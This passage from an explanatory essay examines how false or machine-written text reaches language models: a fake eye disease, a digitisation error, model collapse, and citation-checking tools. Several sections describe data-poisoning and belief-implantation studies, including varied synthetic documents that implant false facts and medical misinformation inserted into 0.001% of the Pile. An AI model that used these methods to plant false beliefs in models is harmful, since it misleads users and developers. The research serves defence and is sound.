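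Legal and clinical writing is naturally repetitive, and a simple threshold wrongly flagged 21% of it when the target was 5%. A better method of setting the threshold cut this to 4.4%, although the test documents came from templates, not real contracts or patient notes. The three-model comparison is also slow, taking 3,674 to 7,047 hours per billion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) on one processor core without the usual optimisations. Large corpora contain trillions of tokens.

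SynthSentry can only score batches of documents, because a short document gives too little signal to judge alone. It also measures style, so it could flag a batch of accurate machine-written bulletins and pass a human-written report full of invented sources. Deleting suspicious batches can also remove documents worth keeping. In one test, Myakala and colleagues planted eight facts in a small collection, and only five or six of the fact documents were left after they deleted three-quarters of the batches.

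### Which route the invented eye disease took

A chatbot that repeats a false report may have retrieved it or learned it in training. Deleting the page and all its copies prevents retrieval but doesn't remove what the model learned. The case of bixonimania shows why the two should be treated as separate problems, though news coverage often treats them as one.

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and blamed it on screens. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints. The preprints' lead author had a name that translates as "lying loser", and one paper stated that it was entirely made up. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and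 relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light.

Retrieval is far more likely than training data to explain the result. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains it mainly by training data, and by Common Crawl in particular. But the first blog post appeared on 16 March 2024 and the first preprint on 26 April. For a model to have learned the term by the end of April, Common Crawl would have had to scan the post, and a developer would have had to filter the data, train a model and release it, all within about six weeks. In the same interview, Osmanovic Thunström recalled that the chatbots picked up the posts "immediately" and mentioned the chatbots' access to live information.

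The later answers are harder to explain. By 2025 a chatbot would suggest bixonimania from symptoms alone, but only after the conversation had ruled out more common conditions. By then developers could have trained new models on the preprints, or the chatbots could still have been searching the web. Neither account of the experiment describes a test with web search switched off, which would distinguish between these explanations. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web so why don't they*, users often cannot tell whether a chatbot has searched because chatbots are inconsistent about when they do so. Several chatbots corrected their answers soon after *Nature* reported the experiment in April 2026, which is also consistent with web search, since a search finds news coverage immediately.

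The preprint server has removed both papers, but this did not end retrieval because a peer-reviewed article had already cited one of them and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. The journal later retracted the article.

### A nonsense term that models did learn

There is better evidence of learning for the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two papers from the 1950s. The software that digitised them joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase reappeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through mistranslation, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025 it was in 22 papers on Google Scholar.

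Snoswell and colleagues gave several models extracts from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. In a version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most probable completions all contained it. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. By comparing what is known about each model's training data, the researchers identified Common Crawl as the most likely source.

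This last step is an inference, because GPT-3 has more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and might reproduce a rare phrase that was in both models' training data. But completing an extract does not involve a web search, so the phrase must have come from the models' parameters. The case shows that a rare technical error can pass through filtering and persist in several generations of models. However, the error came from scanning the original papers, which no chatbot wrote.

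The phrase would be awkward to remove from training data even though it is now well known. Snoswell and colleagues point out that a filter that deleted every page containing it would also delete the articles that explain why it is wrong.

### How often a model has to see a false statement

Models retain facts largely through repetition. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) measured how many artificial facts models could store and found a limit of about two bits per parameter, or 250 megabytes for a model with a billion parameters. To reach that limit, the training text had to express each fact about 1,000 times. A model may learn a single fact from fewer mentions, but one mention in one report will usually have little effect. When other documents copy a false reference, it looks better established to human readers, and models are also more likely to learn it.

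The form of the repetition also matters. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues had a language model write about 40,000 documents for each false claim, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and used the mixture to further train Llama 3.3 70B, a large downloadable model. Two of the 24 claims were that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F and that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane.

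The models also used the claims in other tasks. One used the wrong baking temperature when asked to write code for a smart oven. Models agreed with most of the claims only slightly less when told that their training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense. They continued to agree with most of the claims after a debate in which a second model pointed out contradictions. The training worked less well for claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

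Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of the documents was a key reason for this success, since training on paraphrases of a single text generalised less well. Professional claims also spread through varied documents, from a trade article to a consultancy report to a newspaper story, and removing duplicates does not remove that variety. But no claim in a consultancy report is likely to appear 40,000 times or make up half of what a model trains on.

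Smaller amounts of false text also have effects. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a model on 100 passages from Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, which made up 1.76% of its additional training text. The posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. The researchers asked the model for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. It asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text.

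#### Medical misinformation in a pretraining corpus

Slocum's and Tian's teams both gave already trained models extra training on text rich in the false claim. In a pretraining corpus, the claim would be far more diluted. A team at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, tested the effect of diluted misinformation in a study that *Nature Medicine* published in January 2025. They inserted machine-written medical misinformation into as little as 0.001% of the Pile, a widely used public training dataset. Harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, while scores on standard tests did not change.

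In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens, or about 37 reports of 20,000 words each. This percentage understates how much of the text on a given topic was false, because the researchers aimed the false text at particular medical topics. If a topic takes up 0.01% of a corpus, replacing 0.001% of the corpus with falsehoods about that topic replaces a tenth of the text on it. The researchers simulated a deliberate attack, in which every inserted article pushed a harmful claim. Careless guidance contains scattered errors among mostly true statements, so the same amount of it would probably do less harm.

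The unchanged test scores matter more for professional guidance than the 4.8%. Tian and Rizoiu also found little change in test scores when they trained a model on false statements about capital cities. The model scored 0.31 percentage points lower on a broad knowledge test than one trained on matching true statements, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. A developer who relied on general tests would not notice that a model had learned a handful of false facts.

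### Labelling the source of each document

A model might learn less from bad documents if it could tell where they came from. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that when training texts conflict, models favour the ones that appear trustworthy. *Physics of Language Models* reports a more direct experiment. When the training text held seven junk tokens for every useful one, the model could store only a twentieth as much useful knowledge, even though it saw each useful fact 100 times. Much of that loss disappeared when the researchers began each useful document with a marker, much like the address of the website it came from. The model learned from the text itself, without being told, which marker meant good text.

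Labels of this kind may help less against false guidance, because the junk in that experiment was useless but did not contradict the useful facts. A site's address would also identify a document as coming from a government department or a Big Four firm, whose other pages are mostly sound. The address would therefore make the children's health report or Deloitte's workforce plan more credible to the model, as the name on the cover does for human readers.

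*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested documents that each began with a tag stating the false claim the document assumed, for example that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had vanished. At the lowest of three learning rates (the size of the adjustment a model makes at each training step), the model accepted the false claim only when the tag was present. At the two higher rates, it also accepted the claim without the tag. To use this method against false guidance, a developer would have to know which claims in a document to isolate, and could then simply delete them.

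Slocum and colleagues found that labeling a document as false helped stop models from learning its claim only when the claim was egregious. A publisher's withdrawal notice at the top of an archived report might therefore do little to stop a model from learning a plausible figure in the report.

Source labels can also help developers trace an error. *DebugLM* (2026) trained models to name the dataset behind each answer, and a version built on Llama 3 named the correct one about 96% of the time on average. The datasets were few and distinct, which made the task much easier than identifying one report among billions of pages.

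### Why niche professional questions are the most exposed

True statements vastly outnumber false ones about well-known facts, but they may not on specialist topics. Suppose that 10,000 pages give the correct date of a famous judgment and ten give a wrong one. Then 99.9% of the pages the model reads about that date are correct. But if four pages correctly estimate how long loyalty fraud goes undetected and ten repeat a consultancy's unsourced figure, 71% of the pages it reads on that question give the doubtful figure.

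Fabricated references are worse still, because there is no correct version to contradict them. Nobody writes a page saying that McKinsey did not publish a "Loyalty Economics Report" until someone notices the reference. Slocum and colleagues tested similar claims about events after the model's training data ended, which the data did not contradict. They describe such claims as often plausible to the model even before any extra training.

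Developers can also favour reliable websites and delete documents they know to be bad. This works against spam and content farms, but the false references in Australia, Newfoundland and Washington came from sites that any sensible list of reliable sources would include. Removing a document's effect on a model after training is harder. *OriginBlame* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model forget particular authors by targeting their records in its training data, but some of what they had written could still be extracted afterwards. The test covered only three authors and one model.

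Another option is to screen a model's answers. The NYU Langone team compared answers with a database of established medical relationships and caught 91.9% of the harmful ones, although about one flag in five was a false alarm. Researchers have spent decades compiling such databases for medicine, but nobody maintains one that covers the cost of recruiting nurses in rural Canada or the number of companies using AI agents.

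#### Whether later training and retrieval correct errors

Further training on correct text repairs part of the damage. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a guessing game in which a fixed rule picks a capital city from a model's yes-or-no answers. After training on 1,000 false statements per country, such as that Berlin is the capital of France, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8–100% of direct questions, but their answers in the game led to it in only 2.7–21.3% of rounds. Training on the true statements restored the direct answers but not the game results.

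A similar split appeared in the bushfire tests. Models did not retain the inflated number but still told the story of arson arrests. The misleading wording produced that story even when the posts gave the correct count of 24. Most corrections to professional reports change a figure or a footnote and leave the surrounding account in place. A model trained on both versions of such a report could give the right figure when asked and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

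Retrieval corrects errors well when an authoritative text exists and the system finds it, as the tests on German statutes showed. On obscure questions, the search may find only the false document and its copies, as seems to have happened when three chatbots all cited EY on loyalty fraud. *The SMeL Test* (2025) examines such cases by giving a model a single document from an untrustworthy source and a factual question that the document answers. The model should decline to repeat the answer, but most models repeated it.

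A false claim can have more influence when several documents repeat it. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), Schuster, Gautam and Markert gave 13 downloadable models conflicting information from different sources. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating a less trusted source's claim could reverse this preference. The researchers' new method reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. Even a model that always trusted institutions would accept a false claim from a government report if no other institution had addressed the question.

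The experiments therefore support the fifth premise as a claim about what can happen. Models do learn particular false facts from documents, and plausible claims that face no competing information are the easiest to implant. The experiments do not show that any model has learned a false fact from machine-written professional guidance, and no published study appears to have looked for one. Researchers could test for this using the two invented books that Deloitte attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford in a government report that went online in 2025. They could ask models about the books with web search switched off, and compare models whose training data ended before the report with models whose data ended after it. The older models are needed because a model can also invent the same title independently, as several seem to have done with the datafication article that Williamson never wrote.

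## Model collapse

The fifth premise also covers models getting worse at everything because machine-written text has filled their training data. This is usually called model collapse, a loss of accuracy and variety in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models.

Model collapse differs from the learning of particular false facts in that it usually takes several rounds of training and can happen even if every document is accurate. For example, if models write correct but ordinary summaries of employment law, and later models are trained mostly on those summaries, successive models will gradually lose the unusual cases that the summaries leave out.

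### A worked example

The simplest version replaces the language model with a normal distribution (a bell curve), which has only two parameters, its mean and variance. The first model is the curve whose mean and variance match those of n numbers drawn from the original curve. Each later model is fitted in the same way to n new numbers drawn only from the model before it.

If the calculation of the variance divides by n, the result is slightly too small on average, because the numbers lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. Each round therefore shrinks the expected variance by the same factor:

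expected variance after t rounds = (1 − 1/n)^t × original variance

With n = 100, each round removes 1% of the variance on average, so about 37% (0.99^100) is left after 100 rounds. In the median run only about 13% is left, and a few runs in which the variance grew pull the average up. The centre of the curve also shifts from round to round, because each sample's mean differs a little from the mean of the curve that produced it.

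Statisticians usually divide by n − 1 to correct the shrinkage. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, shows that the expected variance, which is the average over many runs, then stays constant, but the variance in any single run still shrinks towards zero. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore argues for defining collapse by what happens to one series of models, since a developer trains only one.

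Larger samples slow model collapse. With a sample size of 1 million, 100 rounds remove only about 0.01% of the expected variance. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) calculates how fast collapse happens for several simple distributions and concludes that it takes a long time with many samples.

### The *Nature* experiment

Most of the public concern goes back to a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They describe an early stage, when a model loses rare material, and a late stage, when its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. Sampling is part of the cause, as in the bell curve example. The model may also be too simple to represent the data, or the training procedure may fail to find the best fit.

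Rare material disappears first because a sample can easily miss it. Suppose one document in 10,000 discusses a particular tribunal decision, and the next model trains on 10,000 documents drawn from the same mixture. The chance that none of them mentions the decision is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. If that happens and the old documents are gone, no later model can recover the information.

To test this on language, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. They split the text into 64-token blocks and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each one, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, had it generate another, and so on. Perplexity on real Wikipedia text, where lower is better, rose from 20 to 28. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original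 text, performance declined only slightly.

One prompt was about medieval church towers. The model trained on real text answered with a passage about Revival architecture, but it described an 18th-century church that "dates from the late 19th century", so it was inventing facts before it had seen any machine-written training data from the experiment. Later generations lost the subject as well. The fifth listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

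The experiment's conditions were harsher than the web's in two ways. Except in the test that kept 10% of the original text, each generation's output entirely replaced the previous generation's training text. The researchers also generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so tends to drop unusual wording. To test whether repeated phrases caused the degradation, they penalised repetition, but this doubled the perplexity.

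### Adding data instead of replacing it

Releasing a new model doesn't remove existing data from the web. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when each model generation's output replaces the old training data and when it is added to that data instead.

Their mathematical version uses linear regression, which predicts a number from several measurements. The first model fits T real examples. Each later round produces T new examples whose answers come from the previous model plus random noise. If the new examples replace the old ones, the error after n rounds is n times that of the first model. If they join the old ones, the error is that of the first model multiplied by

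1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. The batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the data at that point, so its noise moves the fit 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The researchers also considered a third case, in which the old data disappear but each synthetic batch is larger than the last. The terms are then 1/i instead of 1/i², and their sum grows slowly but without limit.

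| Rounds | Old data replaced | Old data replaced by ever larger batches | New data added to old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

The figures are multiples of the first model's error. The third column shows that more synthetic text does not make up for losing the real text unless the amount grows very quickly. In *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2025) explain this as a random walk, where each round moves the model a random step and larger samples make the steps smaller. They proposed a filter that selects data to pull the model back towards the truth, and tested it on simple distributions, not on language.

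Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a dataset of 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Error rose over the generations when synthetic data replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell when synthetic data was added to it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated TinyStories, so "real" data in this experiment means only the data that came first. In image models, error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

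The accumulating case pessimistically assumes that people add no new writing to the web. It also optimistically assumes that errors in machine text are random noise around the right answer, so they partly cancel out. Invented references do not cancel out, because reports can copy them from one another. If one report cites a McKinsey study that does not exist and another copies the citation, both contain the same error.

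### Eight definitions

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions in use:

| Definition | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic rise in error | Average error on real data gets much worse, quickly |
| Any rise in error | Average error is higher than with real data alone |
| Unbounded rise in error | Average error grows without limit over the generations |
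| Collapsing variance | Outputs become nearly identical |
| Changed scaling law | More data improves the model at a different rate than real data would |
| Lost or merged categories | Whole kinds of content vanish or blur together |
| Lost tails | Rare content vanishes |
| New hallucinations | The model produces things that the real data would never contain |

Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same result shows collapse. In one study of generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The study called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted it as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising. The *Nature* paper also shifts between definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues examined its earlier preprint, whose definitions concern lost tails and merged categories. The preprint's language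 experiment measured perplexity, which rose, then fell, and settled 12.5–50% above that of the first model.

Schaeffer, Koyejo and their colleagues conclude in their position paper that a catastrophic or unbounded rise in error is unlikely, because developers keep their old data, collect more data and filter it better. The leading laboratories already hold copies of the web from before chatbots. The researchers expect models to lose rare content but cannot predict how much. Schaeffer and Koyejo also co-wrote the paper on accumulating data, so they are partly defending their own earlier result. Their argument about how developers handle data does not depend on that result.

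The paper also estimates how long it would take to reach total collapse, when a model can produce only one thing. It uses a simple model where each generation copies the frequencies in the last sample. The time is proportional to the sample's size multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. With a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse. This is reassuring, but a single round of training could still lose a tribunal decision that appears in three documents.

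### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a gloomier result by asking a different question. They did not follow a chain of generations. They trained one model on a fixed mixture of real and synthetic data and asked whether more data of the same mixture would keep improving it. In the simplest version of their regression model, the answer is

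error ≈ σ² × d/n + m² × c²

Here σ² is the noise in the data, d the number of measurements per example, n the number of examples, and m the share of examples that are synthetic. c² measures how far the synthetic data's answers are from the real ones. More data shrinks the first part towards zero but doesn't change m² × c². The model learns a blend of the true relationship and the synthetic one, and more examples only help it estimate that blend more precisely.

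The paper's abstract states that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. This is correct under the paper's definition, since the error no longer falls to zero. But at 1%, the remaining error is 0.01², or one ten-thousandth, of c². A developer would notice it only after reducing every other source of error to a similar level. Giving the synthetic examples less weight helps, but in this model the best weight is close to zero when real data are plentiful.

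The researchers also mixed real and synthetic children's stories and trained GPT-2 models on them. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement that normally comes with more data. The improvement had not stopped completely, although the researchers expect it eventually would. When trained only on synthetic stories, larger models did better at first and worse once the dataset grew very large.

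The survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, August 2026) describes this paper as being about models whose outputs become almost deterministic. The citation is correct, but the paper is about error that stops falling and does not support that description.

### When some fresh human text remains

The web is partly machine-written, and people are still adding their own writing to it. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, study this mixture with a simplified language model that estimates the probability of each next word. Each generation trains on a new sample in which a share m comes from the previous model and the rest is fresh human text, with no labels to distinguish the two.

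If every generation uses a large sample of the same size, the error settles at 1/(1 − m²) times that of the first model. If the samples grow and the human share stays above some fixed level, the error falls to zero. Accumulating old data without adding new human text cannot bring the error to zero.

The square of the machine share appears in this result and in that of Dohmatob and colleagues, which makes them easy to compare:

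| Machine share of training data | Error that more data cannot remove, as a share of c² (Dohmatob and colleagues) | Long-run error with constant sample size, relative to the first model (Bakshi and Chakraborty) |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.4% | 1.004 |
| 24% | 5.8% | 1.06 |
| 50% | 25% | 1.33 |
| 90% | 81% | 5.3 |

The first two rows match the shares that Visokay and colleagues estimated for .gov pages and for the web as a whole. Both models predict modest damage at those levels, but they predict that damage would grow quickly if the share passed half.

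The two papers differ on what happens as data grow because they assume different sources of machine text. Bakshi and Chakraborty assume that it comes from the previous model, whose output gets closer to human text as its training data grow. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a source with a fixed error. Professional documents probably contain both kinds of text. Chatbots' general prose improves with each release, but a consultant who asks a chatbot for examples of companies using AI agents and doesn't check the answers can keep introducing the same kind of false claim, whichever model is current.

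AI-generated text probably makes up a larger share of the material on some niche professional topics than of the web as a whole. Nobody seems to have measured the share by topic, so it is unclear which row of the table applies to the subjects where practitioners rely most on grey literature.

Most experiments find that some real text prevents the worst outcomes. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) reports that language models kept improving on unseen Wikipedia text when 10% of the data in each round was real. Without real data, variety fell almost to zero. *SIGMA* (2026), however, found a mild but steady narrowing of variety over 50 generations, each of which restarted from the same base model and generated fresh synthetic text. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small fixed shares of real data are not enough, and treats the amount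 needed as an open question. The disagreement may arise partly because some experiments add new real text each round while others reuse one fixed collection, which can teach a model only so much.

#### Filtering out machine text

Bakshi and Chakraborty also calculate what happens if developers first filter the data with a detector. At the error rates that Visokay and colleagues measured for the open classifier on English text, filtering a corpus that is 24% machine-written would reduce the machine share to about 8.5% and remove about a fifth of the documents.

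Filtering training data with a detector such as SynthSentry would help against collapse but do little about false references, because a detector does not test whether a text is true. Since the detector's false alarms cluster on particular websites, filtering could also remove most of the genuine pages from some organisations.

### Many models that share one web

Most of this research follows a single line of models, but text from many companies' chatbots ends up on the same web. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, draw models as points, with an arrow wherever one model learns from another's output. They define collapse as an error significantly larger than the same amount of natural data would give. A model avoids collapse if all the sources it learns from can be traced back to a stable one, such as human text. It collapses if it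 learns from a model that has lost this connection, even if it also has a good source.

Suppose a firm repeatedly retrains an in-house model only on that model's own reports. Under the conditions this account assumes, that model would collapse, and so would a second model trained on both those reports and the public web. A model trained on the output of a chatbot whose training data included human text would not collapse. General-purpose models have many human sources, so on this account the danger is greatest in closed systems whose output leaks into other models' training data.

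Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, treats contamination like an infectious disease that passes back and forth between collections of text and models. Models "infect" collections by adding synthetic text to them, and collections infect the models trained on them. Filtering and retraining are the equivalent of recovery. As with a disease, the outcome depends on a reproduction number:

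R₀ = √[(βD × βM) / ((γD + μD) × (γM + μM))]

The two β values are the monthly rates at which data and models become infected, the γ values are the rates at which they recover, and the μ values are the rates at which old data and old models drop out of use. Contamination dies out if R₀ is below 1 and persists if it is above 1. Wang's central estimates give an R₀ of √[(0.216 × 0.340) / (0.119 × 0.090)], or 2.62. The optimistic scenario gives 1.10 and the pessimistic scenario gives 6.63.

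Wang calls these figures illustrative. The contamination rate for data comes from six data points, and the recovery rate is based on a guess that detectors catch 85% of machine text and 12% of platforms use them. A more basic problem is that the model counts a collection as infected once its synthetic share passes a threshold, and assumes that this harms the models trained on it. An R₀ above 1 therefore predicts that machine text will remain in training data, which few people doubt, but does not measure how much worse those models become.

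In Wang's experiments on 192 chains of GPT-2 models, using Wikipedia text and Shakespeare, more synthetic text did more damage, and the share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.68 to 0.38. Wang used a further 1,088 runs to test whether text from several models is safer than text from one. When all the data was synthetic, using several sources improved perplexity by about two points, a difference barely distinguishable from chance. The benefit disappeared when only half the data was synthetic. The variety of chatbots on the market may therefore offer little protection, though GPT-2 is far smaller than current systems.

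### Whether these tests measure truth

Perplexity and variety are poor indicators of whether references are real. Changing the year of one citation from 2019 to 2021 does not noticeably change the perplexity of a long report, and an invented title in the usual form can be as easy to predict as a genuine one. A model could score well on every measure described so far and still cite studies that do not exist.

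A few studies look at content. *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) trained two small models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, on questions about medical research. Over four generations, each model learned from its predecessor's answers, while a control group always learned from the original human answers. The recursive models became less accurate at naming diseases and chemicals, and the supplied research text supported fewer of their answers. Their answers also got longer, which might have made them seem more thorough. However, the experiment has the same weakness as the *Nature* one, because the synthetic answers completely replaced the human ones.

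*ForTIFAI* (2025) uses a passage about the basketball player Michael Jordan's gambling to illustrate how text can lose factual accuracy but remain fluent. A model cannot go back and correct a wrong fragment, so it continues with a story that fits the mistake. Myakala and colleagues designed SynthSentry, their tool for checking contamination, partly because of earlier evidence that fluency and factual accuracy diverge under recursive training. If this happens generally, readers would find it hard to notice the decline in guidance written by later models.

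### Synthetic data that developers choose

AI developers also put machine-written text into training data on purpose, often with good results. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) distinguishes rephrasing, in which a model rewrites existing web pages in clear prose or as questions and answers, from generating textbook-style material from scratch.

*From Data to Device* (2026) describes ELMOD, a German model with 2.7 billion parameters. Its developers used another model to rewrite about 84 billion tokens of web text they had judged to have little educational value, turning it into textbooks, children's textbooks or blog posts. A version trained only on the rewritten text performed as well as versions trained on better original text, and clearly better than one trained on poor text. This result contradicts the idea that machine-written text is harmful in itself.

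A model can even improve by training on its own rephrasings of a text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) cites an experiment in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model studied articles totalling 1.3 million tokens. Repeated training on the originals raised its accuracy on questions about them by up to 3.5%, while training on 840 million tokens of its own rephrasings raised it by 16.6%. The gain came from seeing the same information in many forms. A model with 1 billion parameters was too weak to produce useful rephrasings.

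These methods differ from careless publication in ways one would expect from the theory. The information comes from existing documents, and developers choose the prompts, test the result and can mix in original text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that the wording of the rephrasing prompt mattered most, that mixing in good original web text largely made up for poor sources, and that variety in the output mattered more than consistent formatting.

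Some professional writing resembles this process. A law firm that has a model turn a new statute into a client briefing is rephrasing a reliable source, and training on the briefing might do no harm. But a consultant who asks a model to supply evidence for a claim is asking for information that may not be in any source.

Estimates of how much synthetic text is safe are still partly guesswork. Xie and Hu recommend at most 10% for medical, legal and financial tasks, 30–50% for models that follow general instructions, and 60–90% for low-risk creative work. They present these figures as practical guidance and do not test the limits experimentally. A single percentage also does not account for the quality of the synthetic text, which matters as much as the amount in Dohmatob and colleagues' formula.

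Deliberate rephrasing could make false facts easier to learn even while it improves a model overall. In the Llama experiment, the rephrasings contained about 650 times as much text as the original articles. If one of those articles had included an invented statistic, the model might have been trained on it in hundreds of different wordings. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents are an effective way to implant a false belief. *It's All Training* (2026) warns that when a generating model adds claims and nobody checks them, its hallucinations pass to the model that trains on its text. Its method ties every fact the new model must memorise to a Wikipedia passage. That guards against facts the generator makes up, but an error already in the passage would still reach the new model.

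## Tools that check citations

An organisation that catches a false reference before publishing a document prevents it from misleading readers or entering a training corpus. Several free programs now check whole reference lists. They are useful for a first screening, but in an ordinary document most of the references they flag are sound.

### How a reference checker works

The program first finds the reference list and splits it into entries. In a LaTeX file, codes mark where each entry begins. A PDF has no such codes, and misread PDFs produced the false 17% figure in the first version of the survey-paper audit. The program then parses each entry, sorting its text into authors, title, year, publication and any identifier. Xu and colleagues use a standard parsing program for this and fall back on a language model when it fails.

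If a reference has a DOI, the checker looks it up and compares the registered title with the title in the reference, because a working DOI may belong to a different work. The corrected survey-paper audit, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, found 30 references to real works that gave another work's identifier. If the reference has no usable identifier, the checker searches for its title in indexes such as Crossref (a registry of publishers' records), OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. No index is complete, so better checkers search several.

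The checker then measures how similar the cited title is to the closest one it found. Xu and colleagues accept a similarity above 0.9, which can let a false title through. Suppose a study is titled "Night Staffing and Falls in Rural Hospitals" and a reference has "Urban" instead of "Rural". Three single-character changes turn one 43-character title into the other, so the similarity is 1 − 3/43, or 0.93, and the checker accepts a study that does not exist. To prevent this, İlter also requires every longer word in the cited title to have a close counterpart in the record.

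References with a strong match pass, and a person reviews the rest. A good checker separates works it did not find from works it could not check, for example because an index did not respond. Human review matters because the automatic categories are crude. İlter's software labelled 49 references as not found or as having another work's identifier, but only five of these were fabrications. It labelled the other eight fabrications as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works.

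### How well current tools perform

In July 2026, Badalova and Mayr compared five free tools on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 33 faulty and 71 sound.

| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
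| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Even the most lenient tool flagged 28% of the sound references. The test was small, and one document supplied 26 of the 33 faulty references, so that document's formatting may have affected the results. The faulty references also included real works with a wrong title or venue. Badalova and Mayr blame the errors partly on PDF extraction and gaps in the databases, and recommend checking every flagged reference by hand.

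*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) avoided the extraction problem by testing checkers on 2,526 ready-parsed entries, many of them deliberately altered or invented. Twelve of the 13 checkers in its main comparison were language models that judged each entry from memory. In the main test set, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught only 48% of the false entries and wrongly flagged 5% of the sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% and wrongly flagged 16%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% and wrongly flagged 70%. Many of the models did worse on papers published after their training data ended, because they flagged unfamiliar titles as false.

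Database access raised GPT-5.1's catch rate from 84% to 97%, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 41% to 48%, because the model tended to flag an entry as soon as one database lacked it. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a work only if every database lacks it. Their own two-stage checker sends a language model only the entries that ordinary software cannot settle. It caught 99% of the false entries and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the sound ones. However, they developed the software alongside the test, so they treat this result as an upper limit on its performance.

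*Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that its checker flagged 94 of 100 fabricated references from NeurIPS papers. The test included no valid references, so it did not measure false alarms, and a program that flagged every reference would have scored 100.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a checker catches 99% of fabricated references and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones, which is better than any tool in the two comparisons. If 0.14% of references are fabricated, as in the corrected survey-paper audit, then among 10,000 references it would catch about 14 fabrications and wrongly flag about 100 sound references. Only about 12% of those 114 flags would be correct, and investigating them all at ten minutes each would take 19 hours.

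In general, if p is the share of references that are fabricated, s the share of those that the checker catches, and f the share of sound references that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

The same calculation for some of the tested tools gives:

| Checker | Fabrications caught (of 14) | Sound references flagged (of 9,986) | Share of flags that are right |
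|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical checker | 14 | 100 | 12% |
| Two-stage checker (Kim and colleagues) | 14 | 369 | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 499 | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 1,608 | 0.8% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 8 | 2,813 | 0.3% |
| RefChecker | 14 | 5,063 | 0.3% |

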